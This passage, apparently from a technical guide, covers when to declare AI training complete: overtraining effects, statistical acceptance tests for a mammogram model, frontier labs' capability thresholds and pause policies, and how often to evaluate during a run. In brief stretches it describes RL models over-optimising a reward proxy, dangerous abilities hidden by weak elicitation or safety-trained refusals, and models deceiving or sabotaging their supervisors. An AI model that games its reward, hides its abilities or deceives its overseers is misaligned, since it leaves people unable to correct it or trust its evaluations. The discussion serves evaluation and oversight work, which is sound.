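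Some developers skip learning rate decay. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, 2026) pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion weights under several schedules, then fine-tuned each at a range of learning rates and kept its best result. At 8 billion weights, the model without decay finished pretraining with a validation loss 0.127 higher than the best decayed model. That difference is over four times the reduction in loss that the 2022 formula predicts from doubling Chinchilla's data. A team judging by loss alone would have rejected the model without decay, but after fine-tuning it scored 1.1 points higher than the best of the others, averaged over three benchmarks. The same reversal occurred at 1 billion weights, though the lead was only 0.3 points.

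### When longer pretraining makes a model harder to fine-tune

A base model can thus improve by its own measure but become a worse starting point for the next stage. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) reported that very long pretraining can have this effect. They fine-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining run of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion weights, to follow instructions. They chose the best learning rate for each checkpoint and averaged the results of three fine-tuning runs.

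Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always helped. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction following than the one with 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. Its overall performance fell to that of a checkpoint with 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of its pretraining gave no overall benefit after fine-tuning. The decline began beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens. A model with 7 billion weights showed no such decline under the same conditions, at least up to 3 trillion tokens.

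Springer and colleagues attributed the decline to growing sensitivity, meaning that the longer a model was pretrained, the more a change of a given size damaged what it had learned. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that the falling learning rate causes much of this sensitivity. They estimated sensitivity by nudging the weights at random and measuring how much the predictions changed. In Apertus 8B and SmolLM3, two models trained with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, sensitivity stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply when the decay began. At that point, fine-tuning SmolLM3 also began to destroy more of its earlier abilities.

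This fits the results without decay and suggests a less drastic remedy than shortening pretraining, but it is probably only part of the explanation. In a separate experiment with models of 15 to 90 million weights, Springer and colleagues gave every run its own schedule, ending at a learning rate of zero, and sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens. Rofin and colleagues worked mostly with models of 1 to 3 billion weights and say that their evidence linking decay to sensitivity is correlational. These results are not enough to set a frontier model's token budget, but they justify the modest precaution of putting several late pretraining checkpoints through the same short fine-tuning and comparing the results before declaring pretraining finished.

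### When reward rises and quality falls

In RL the run owner often watches the reward curve, which can be more misleading. Much RL for chat models relies on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Developers then use its score as the reward.

The reward model has learned only from a sample of answers. If longer answers in that sample were usually better, it may score longer answers higher. RL then makes the answers longer, which helps at first. Eventually the answers are longer than any in the sample and the extra length no longer helps readers, but the reward keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

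Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model took the place of people and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, ran RL on a language model against each of them, and used the gold model to score the results. The gold score first rose and then fell, closely following this curve:

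R = d(a − b log d)

R is the gold score relative to the start of RL. The distance d measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave at the start. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants a and b depend on the reward model and are unrelated to the exponents in the scaling formula. Log is the natural logarithm.

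The score R peaks where its slope, a − b log d − b, is zero. This gives a best distance of d = e^(a/b − 1) and a peak score of b × d. With invented values a = 1 and b = 0.4, the score peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5. It returns to its starting level at d = e^(a/b), which is always about 2.7 times the best distance. In these experiments KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to steps. By the formula, a run about 2.7 times as long as the best one would lose everything it had gained.

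A run owner could in principle collect independent judgments at a few early checkpoints, fit a and b, and forecast the peak. But the forecast is sensitive to errors in b. If b in the example is 0.3 instead of 0.4, the peak moves from 4.5 to 10.3. It is safer to use the predicted peak to decide when to collect more judgments than to decide when to stop.

Larger reward models had a smaller b and therefore a later peak, whereas a larger language model peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one. Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In these experiments the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve quality at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Because the gold model stood in for human judges, the experiments also don't cover cases where people prefer an answer that only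 looks good.

The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and found that the same curve fitted well when GPT-4 judged quality. Developers still lack a way to work out from their preference data how far training can go. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments varied the amount of preference data but produced no explicit law for its effect.

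### Forecasting a plateau in RL

For mathematics and programming, software can often check the answer itself, which leaves less room for this kind of error. The run owner's question is then how much higher the score can go. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on this question. RL reuses its training problems, so they held back 1,000 problems and measured the share the model solved every 100 steps. An S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, fitted the results:

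P = P₀ + (P_max − P₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

P is the share of problems solved after an amount of computing C, P₀ is the share at the start, and P_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the computing needed for half of the possible gain, and s sets the steepness. Suppose P₀ is 30%, P_max is 60% and s is 2. At four times C_mid, the model solves 58.2% of the problems, and doubling the computing raises this to 59.5%. That gain of 1.3 percentage points is smaller than the uncertainty in the ceiling, which Khatri and colleagues put at 2 points after repeating one run three times.

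In their largest test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. They also found that the ceiling depends on the training method. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A flat curve may therefore mean that the current method has reached its ceiling, while a different one would still improve the same model.

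Later work casts some doubt on early forecasts. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the sigmoid with a curve that has no ceiling and rises by the same amount with every doubling of compute. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps of two runs, where the two were often almost indistinguishable, and then continued the runs to step 350, using nearly twice the compute. After step 200, the run trained only on mathematics followed the curve without a ceiling more closely, while the run trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. The forecasts held up well for mathematics but were unreliable for coding and planning.

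Most runs end before the curve bends, which makes its ceiling hard to estimate. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) could fit a ceiling properly only for its smallest model, with 20 million weights. For the rest, the loss at the end of pretraining was a more useful predictor, and it correlated strongly with the score after a given amount of RL. More pretraining tokens also meant faster improvement in RL. These results may be compatible with the findings on overtraining, which came from different models and different later training. A base model could well respond better to RL and worse to fine-tuning.

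A plateau rule should therefore rest on measured gains as well as a fitted curve. One workable version is to end the run when the last doubling of compute gained less than a stated amount, the fitted curve predicts no larger gain from the next doubling, and at least one test from outside the training material has also levelled off. The outside test matters because its results can diverge from scores on held-back problems. In runs with small batches, Khatri and colleagues saw those scores keep improving after other benchmarks had stalled.

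### What a flat curve leaves open

All these rules measure the return on further training. If a run levels off far below the standard its users need, the run owner should stop it, but nobody should declare it complete. A run can also meet every completion criterion while it is still improving.

Progress on the training task also doesn't show that the model is fit for other uses. When Cheng and colleagues trained two different base models on the same mathematics problems, both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other declined. Even in mathematics, the trained models often solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer when given 1,024 attempts.

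Averages are especially poor at revealing danger. Suppose one token in 100,000 of the validation text concerns methods for making a pathogen more harmful, and the model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 1. This would lower the overall validation loss by only 0.00002, which no run owner would notice, even though the typical probability the model gives to the correct token in those passages would have risen from 5% to 37%.

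The table of invented losses shows that the eye-scan model was at its best after pass 6, but it doesn't show how many of the 400 diseased scans the model would flag.

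## Writing acceptance criteria for a model with a known use

Before training starts, a team building a screening model knows which patients the model will see, which machines will take the images, and how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. Its completion criteria can draw on all of this, but in practice they are often too loose to determine whether training is complete. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) lists typical faults found in audits by TÜV Austria, a certification company. Developers had skipped statistical tests or done them wrongly, used test sets too small for a firm conclusion, or reported accuracy without measures that distinguish types of error.

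### The parts of a criterion

Take a model that looks for breast cancer in mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. Somebody writes: "Training is complete when the model detects cancer with 90% accuracy." If one woman in a hundred has cancer, a program that never flags anyone is 99% accurate. The sentence also leaves open which women the figure covers, which checkpoint it describes, and what happens at 89%. A usable version, with invented numbers, has eight parts:

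| Part | Rewritten criterion |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom the model flags; a scan with no result counts as a miss |
| Test data | 300 women with biopsy-confirmed cancer, drawn at random from clinics that supplied no training images |
| Threshold | 90% |
| Confidence | The lower end of a two-sided 95% Wilson interval must reach the threshold |
| Groups | Separate results for newer and older scanners; the model fails if the upper end of either interval is below 90% |
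| Checkpoint | The one the run owner names by hash before the test, with its cut-off for flagging a scan |
| Tester | An evaluator outside the training team, who alone holds the test images |
| Consequence | If the model fails, training is not complete; if only one scanner type falls short, the approver may limit use to the other after a fresh test |

A second criterion of the same form would limit false alarms among healthy women.

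The acceptance threshold should be based on the model's intended use. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which sets out a method from the University of York, names three sources for the threshold: the performance of an existing system, existing safety standards, and the views of people who know the setting. In its cancer-screening example, the acceptable error rates depend on how well human experts do the task and how closely someone checks the output. If a radiologist also reads every scan, a lower sensitivity may be tolerable. But people tend to defer to machines, so the radiologist may catch fewer of the model's misses than their record without the model suggests.

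The rule about clinics guards against leakage, where information about the test cases reaches the model during training. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a study on detecting pneumonia that used 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Its first version split the images at random, so the same patients appeared in both the training and the validation data, and the model could score well by recognising patients. Performance fell when later versions kept all of each patient's images in the same set.

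The acceptance criteria need a rule for scans on which the model gives no result, because developers have good reason to let a model decline to answer. *Implement model creation, tuning, and grounding*, Statement 22 of the Australian Government's technical standard for AI, requires agencies to identify situations, such as low confidence, in which a system should withhold its output. Suppose the model finds 280 of the 300 cancers and gives no result on 10 of the other 20. The detection rate is 96.6% (280 of 290) if those 10 are left out and 93.3% if they count as misses. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), guidance on updating medical devices that use AI, asks manufacturers whether their main analysis will exclude any patients.

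### How much 300 cases can show

A score of 93.3% looks like a clear pass against a threshold of 90%. Another 300 patients would give a somewhat different score, however, and the Wilson interval allows for this. Its lower end is:

[p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured share, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. With p = 280/300 and n = 300, the lower end of the interval is (0.9333 + 0.0064 − 0.0289) / 1.0128 = 0.899. The interval runs from 89.9% to 95.6%, so the model fails. If the model had found one more cancer, the lower end would have been 90.3% and it would have passed.

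The criterion has to name the type of interval, because "95% confidence" has more than one meaning. In an example that also has a threshold of 90%, Schweighofer and colleagues accept a 5% risk of passing a model that is only just at the threshold. A score of 94 out of 100 fails their test, because a model that is right exactly 90% of the time would do at least that well 11.7% of the time. A score of 188 out of 200 is also 94%, but it passes because that chance falls to 3.2%. Using the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval instead would about halve the accepted risk. As a result, 280 of 300 would pass under their rule, and 188 of 200 would fail under the Wilson rule. Someone who wanted a pass could therefore switch methods after the test and still truthfully report 95% confidence.

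The failure does not show that the model finds fewer than 90% of cancers. It shows that 300 cases were too few to rule this out. A shortcut gives the score that a test of any size requires. The lower end of the interval reaches 90% when the measured share is at least 0.9 + 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/n), which is 0.9 + 0.588/√n. The evaluator can use this before the run to work out how often a good model would pass:

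| Cancers in the test | Number the model must find | Chance of passing if true sensitivity is 92% | If 93.3% | If 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96 | 9% | 20% | 44% |
| 300 | 281 | 17% | 47% | 88% |
| 600 | 555 | 36% | 82% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 919 | 58% | 97% | over 99% |

A model with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% has about a 2% chance of passing in every row. A small test therefore mainly increases the chance that a good model fails, and a team that can collect only 100 cancers should aim for a sensitivity well above 95% or choose a lower threshold before training. Larger tests can be impractical, because if one woman in a hundred has cancer, a random sample needs about 60,000 women to include 600 cancers. Evaluators can instead collect known cancers separately. The estimate of sensitivity is still sound if those cancers are typical, but evaluators can't calculate overall accuracy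 directly from the combined sample.

### Deciding what to do after the failure

The run owner could ask for a larger test. If the true sensitivity is 93.3%, the same checkpoint has an 82% chance of passing on 600 new cancers. The evaluator should not add cases to the old 300 until the total passes, since that repeats the error of stopping at the first good result. Even a test on entirely new cases gives an inadequate model a second chance to pass. Schweighofer and colleagues describe the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error equally among the tests. For two attempts, it would raise the required number of detected cancers to 282 of 300 on the first test and 557 of 600 on the second.

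More training makes sense if the validation results are still improving. If it raised the true sensitivity to 95%, the chance of passing on 300 cancers would rise from 47% to 88%. The team would need new cancers for this test if it had used the first one to decide what to fix. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* warns that changing the data or the training settings after a poor test result may invalidate the test set.

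The results for each scanner type show which option to choose. Suppose the model found 232 of 240 cancers on newer scanners and 48 of 60 on older ones:

| Scanner | Found | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer | 232 of 240 | 96.7% | 93.6% to 98.3% |
| Older | 48 of 60 | 80.0% | 68.2% to 88.2% |

A larger test with the same mix of scanners would probably pass overall, but it would not help women scanned on the older machines. The interval for those machines lies wholly below 90%, so the model also fails the group rule. It is sensible to treat training as incomplete for older scanners, train a copy of the model on more images from them, and test the present checkpoint on 200 fresh cancers from newer scanners. The checkpoint needs to find at least 189, or 190 if the plan divides the permitted error between two attempts. If it finds 192, the approver can declare training complete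 for newer scanners only. Clinics with older machines keep their present procedure.

This narrowing is legitimate because the criterion named both scanner types and allowed the restriction in advance. If the team had searched through age groups, clinics and tumour types after the test, it could probably have found a passing subset for almost any model.

### Criteria that pull against each other

A model's overall score depends on the mix of test cases as well as the model's quality. Schweighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a system that inspects painted metal parts, 80% of them blue and 20% red. In a random sample, the system can reach 80% accuracy by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. In a sample with equal numbers of each colour, 80% overall accuracy implies at least 60% on red parts. Using equal numbers gives errors on red parts more weight, but the score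 no longer predicts performance on the production line. Reporting accuracy separately for each colour avoids this trade-off.

A model with a true sensitivity above 90% can easily fail the same lower-bound rule on a small group. With only 60 cancers from the older scanners, the model would need to find 59 to pass, and one with a true sensitivity of 93.3% would do that about 8% of the time. The rewritten criterion therefore fails a group only when the evidence shows that sensitivity is below 90%. This is a weaker protection, since a small group may have too few cases to show that the model performs poorly on it. Where poor performance could seriously harm a group, the team should collect enough cases to apply the stricter rule.

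Schweighofer and colleagues want developers to correct for the number of requirements they test. This correction matters when passing any one test would count as success, or when the developer will advertise each pass separately. If the model must pass every test, adding tests cannot raise the chance of wrongly accepting it, and a correction only makes good models fail more often.

Some thresholds conflict whatever the sample size. The model gives each scan a score, and the cut-off determines which scans it flags. Lowering the cut-off finds more cancers and also flags more healthy women. One checkpoint might give these invented results:

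| Cut-off | Cancers found | Healthy women flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | 3% |
| 0.3 | 89% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 93% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 15% |

No cut-off in the table meets criteria that require detecting at least 90% of cancers with at most 5% false alarms. Among 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer, lowering the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.2 results in four more detected cancers and 297 more false alarms. Clinicians should decide before training whether that is worthwhile, because it is a medical judgment. Results from a small pilot model, or the past results of human readers, can show whether a pair of requirements is realistic.

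The FDA gives two hypothetical examples of combining such measures. A maker of patient-monitoring software plans to reduce false alarms significantly while keeping sensitivity within a stated margin of the original. A maker of ultrasound software commits to improving both sensitivity and specificity, the share of healthy cases that a model correctly leaves unflagged. The first plan is usually easier to meet, but a margin can allow gradual decline if it is measured against the previous version. If each update may lose two points, five updates could lose ten. The FDA therefore recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest one.

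### What established practice fixes in advance

| Practice | What developers settle before training | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Australian technical standard | System metrics, success criteria, and limits on cost and infrastructure | Requirements for government agencies |
| York's method | Safety requirements derived from hazards, open to later revision | Guidance only |
| FDA change plans | Data, test methods and acceptance criteria for each planned retraining | Optional, but an authorised plan determines which changes can avoid a new review |
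| EASA concept paper | Metrics, acceptable levels and expected performance | Preliminary guidance |

The Australian standard has the broadest checklist. Under Criterion 79, agencies must set assessment criteria for the model against metrics already defined for the whole system. The criteria should cover:

- success factors for specific user needs
- quality thresholds and system performance
- explainability and interpretability
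- security and privacy
- ethics
- tolerance for errors in the output
- tolerance for negative impacts
- error rates, taking account of scale and of people doing similar work

Statement 20 of the standard, *Plan the model architecture*, adds limits on training costs and calls for agencies to consider how they will treat false positives and false negatives. Neither statement sets a sample size or a confidence level, so an agency could arguably comply with both by using the vague criterion about 90% accuracy.

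York's method makes it clearer where a number comes from. Developers first state what the component must do for the whole system to be safe, without mentioning machine learning. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians in their correct positions. Developers then turn this into a measurable requirement that the box the model draws around a pedestrian be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the person. They use the results in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough in a stated setting.

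The method has six stages, and a failed verification can send developers back to any of them, including the requirements. This is reasonable engineering, but it also lets a team lower a threshold it has just missed and present the change as part of the method, so the rules on amendments described earlier are needed here too. In *Sufficiency of the learning process*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson usefully add a "performance deficit report" at the end of training, which informs the people who manage the data about what the model still does badly.

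Hawkins and colleagues wrote mainly for models trained once on labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method to RL, using a delivery vehicle as its example. In RL, the reward influences which situations the model explores and therefore which data it learns from. A team that changes the reward may need to revisit its data requirements.

The FDA's plans apply to later versions of a device. The manufacturer describes each intended change, how it will make and test the change, and the risks, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The developers must not have access to the test data while they work on the model. If a retrained model misses its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer records the failure and does not introduce the change. It may test again only if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan.

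The guidance, which the FDA reissued in August 2025, is not binding, and FDA staff stressed in a webinar that manufacturers need not submit a plan. A plan's legal force comes from a US statute that lets the FDA authorise it, after which changes consistent with the plan don't need a new submission. In one hypothetical case, a maker of ventilator software retrains its model for a planned purpose but has to establish the correct answers by a different method from the one in the plan, so it needs a new submission.

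EASA's paper covers the training process in the most detail. Before formal training, applicants record the model type, the loss function and its link to the performance metrics, acceptable levels of robustness, and the performance they expect on the training, validation and test data. After training, they measure the final model on the test set, check it against each requirement, and try it in adverse conditions such as snow or fog.

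EASA also wants a numerical limit on how much worse the model could perform in operation than in development. Theoretical limits are of little use for large neural networks. Under one formula in the paper, the gap could be up to 55 percentage points for a type of model with a complexity score of one million, trained on ten million examples. The paper's interim alternative is to derive the limit from a large test set, so applicants again have to decide how large a sample they need.

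The paper is not yet definitive guidance. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU AI Act. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to add them to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

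## Setting safety criteria for the most capable models

Unlike the mammogram model, a general-purpose model has no single known use, so no random sample of test cases could represent all its uses. The same model may summarise a contract for one customer, run another customer's servers overnight, and answer a stranger who wants to make a weapon.

Developers of frontier models assess the worst a model could do as well as its average performance. They look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone produce a biological weapon, and for behaviour that goes against instructions, such as deceiving the staff who supervise the model. Then they assess whether their safeguards would hold against both. If a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer needs stronger safeguards before going further, and may have to stop if the developer lacks them. Crossing the threshold does not mean that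 the training has failed.

The burden of proof also changes. The mammogram model found 280 of 300 cancers but failed because the team had not shown that it was good enough. In a test of dangerous abilities, a model passes by scoring low, and it can score low merely because the testers gave it poor tools or too few attempts. The criterion must therefore state how much elicitation the testers must do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' policies, lists provisions on elicitation in only seven of them.

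### Turning a capability threshold into a test

Companies write their thresholds in words. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such a weapon and use it with serious potential for catastrophe. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's leading specialists, who may number only in the hundreds. Each threshold names an actor and an outcome, and the higher one also sets a baseline for comparison, a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

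Evaluators can't test this directly, so they split the threat into stages and choose harmless tasks that need the same skills. Specialists then estimate what score would correspond to real help. Suppose they settle on 60% of 400 tasks. If the developer waited for a model to score 60%, it would already have the dangerous model and might not have the safeguards. It therefore sets an early-warning level below the threshold, with an allowance for everything that could go wrong before the next test. With invented numbers:

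| Allowance | Points |
|---|---|
| Growth before the next test, at up to 5 points per doubling of compute and one test per quadrupling | 10 |
| Better prompts or tools that somebody finds after the test | 6 |
| Sampling error on 400 tasks | 5 |

The early-warning level is 60 − 21 = 39%, or 156 tasks. If the evaluator tested at every doubling, the growth allowance would fall to 5 points and the level could rise to 44%. More frequent testing therefore allows a narrower margin, so fewer harmless models trigger the warning.

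The growth allowance is the weakest of the three because it rests on the assumption that ability will keep rising at its past rate. Anthropic's early rules relied on a similar assumption. They required a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) and the sixfold safety buffer mentioned earlier. A model that just cleared the buffer would reach its next test with a factor of 1.5 to spare. Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024, on the grounds that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists sudden changes in ability as models grow among the limitations of its case on misalignment.

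### A numerical threshold can still need judgment

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes numbers, but applying it can still require judgment. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the usual rate, provided that automation could plausibly explain much of the increase and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In the policy's example, computing and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate would produce two years' growth in one year, an 81-fold increase.

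In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw an unredacted version. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's own figures. In the policy's example, that would mean 76-fold growth in a year instead of 81-fold, a difference too small to measure with confidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed what METR called an early-warning threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

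On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that it based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, and it is reasonable to count expectations because benchmark trends show an acceleration only after the research behind it is done. But a forecast is harder to check than a test score, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

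### What the three policies require

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at "Critical" could open new ones. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a Critical model, given suitable tools and access, can find new security holes by itself and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets. OpenAI gave its Astra model this rating in September 2026.

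OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bars the release of a model rated High until its safeguards are sufficient. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the company as saying that Critical systems "also require safeguards that sufficiently minimize associated risks during development". As written, this means OpenAI can't keep developing a Critical model without such safeguards. But according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, the framework did not yet specify the responses to Critical. It was more definite about High, requiring protection against theft in all three categories and safeguards against misuse when outsiders get access to a model with High biological or cyber abilities. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system.

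Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, still appears to be the newest public version. In May, OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach and published a separate framework for meeting legal requirements. The separate framework's risk tiers also cover harmful manipulation and loss of control. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had announced a rewrite in August. OpenAI's September post on Astra still linked to the 2025 framework.

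Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is based on Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a process of early-warning tests followed by a wider assessment, after which staff explicitly decide whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. The clearest barrier is at release, where an internal body must approve a safety case before any broad deployment, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by the monitoring service ConductAtlas.

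Anthropic's policy was at version 3.4 in early December 2026. It covers the two weapons thresholds, automated research, and misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, where a model has enough access and autonomy to plausibly sabotage the people relying on it.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current text | Version 2, April 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
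| When the company assesses risk | Before release, and during development where a model may be Critical | A report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable or riskier models | Throughout the model's life, starting with early-warning tests |
| Effect on release | High blocks it until safeguards suffice | No automatic block | Needs an approved safety case |
| Effect on training | Critical requires safeguards during development | Delay promised only in two scenarios that depend on competitors | Less definite than the rule on release |

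*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists all three companies among eight whose policies contain conditions for halting development. Its entry for Anthropic seems to describe the policy that the company has since replaced.

### What Anthropic changed about pausing

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if scaling outran its ability to follow its safety procedures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

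The February 2026 rewrite removed it. Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated-research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon, can make the same argument. It will then delay until its own protections match theirs. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it but not necessarily a delay.

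These promises will seldom apply. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either scenario has arisen. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", which makes clear evidence of a safe lead unlikely. Outside the two scenarios, the policy commits the company only to "strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic described the April amendment on this point as mostly a clarification.

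Anthropic's main reason for no longer binding itself to safety pauses is that a careful developer that stops alone lets careless ones set the pace. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Quartz (2026) reported that in June the company added that a credible slowdown would need several leading laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions and check on each other. Training runs are easy to hide, and a laboratory that secretly continued could take the lead.

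Critics replied that Anthropic had known about competition when it made the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that many close observers believed the company had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any laboratory's safety promises worthless. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

The argument that a lone pause achieves nothing is weaker for a short halt than for a long one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race and attributed it to caution rather than to a security incident. *Anthropic hits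 pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company may extend the delay if its progress by January is unsatisfactory, and that its shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Some news stories, including *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), described a pause in releases, which is a different decision from starting a run late.

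The delay shows that Anthropic can still hold back without a promise to do so, but it lacks the outside check that a promise would have added. Anthropic chose the date and length itself, and the criterion "satisfied with its progress" gives outsiders no way to judge in January whether the run should start. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the industry must slow down, though he still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable. The company is also trying out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on more capable successors. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

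### How often to test during a run

Suppose effective compute grows sixteenfold between the first test and the end of a run. An evaluator who tests at every doubling will test four more times, at 2, 4, 8 and 16 times the level at the first test. Testing at every quadrupling gives only two more tests, at 4 and 16 times that level.

To see what can happen in between, take a 16-week run that uses computing at a steady rate, with the first test after one week. The multiples then correspond to weeks. Suppose the model crosses a threshold at five times the starting amount, in week 5:

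| Test interval | Test weeks after the first | Crossing found in | Time undetected | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling | 2, 4, 8, 16 | Week 8 | 3 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Every quadrupling | 4, 16 | Week 16 | 11 weeks | 12 weeks |

With the longer interval, the developer gets its first warning when the model is finished. For eleven weeks, staff would have stored, copied and perhaps used checkpoints under protections meant for a weaker model, and anyone who stole one would have had a dangerous model that the developer considered safe.

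Even testing at every doubling leaves the second half of the run untested until its last day, because each doubling takes as long as all the training before it. If the evaluator instead tests at every doubling or every two weeks, whichever comes first, the example run has eight further tests and no gap longer than two weeks.

Counting compute also misses much of what happens after pretraining. In the K2-Horizon run described earlier, mid-training added about 13% to the number of tokens, and RL and fine-tuning took less than two weeks. A rule based on doublings might never have triggered a test during these stages, even though they teach a model to use tools and carry out long tasks. Anthropic's 2024 rules addressed this by also requiring a full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements from later training. The end of each stage is a more natural time to test. The evaluator should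 also test the checkpoint from just before safety training, since refusals learned afterward can hide an ability the model still has.

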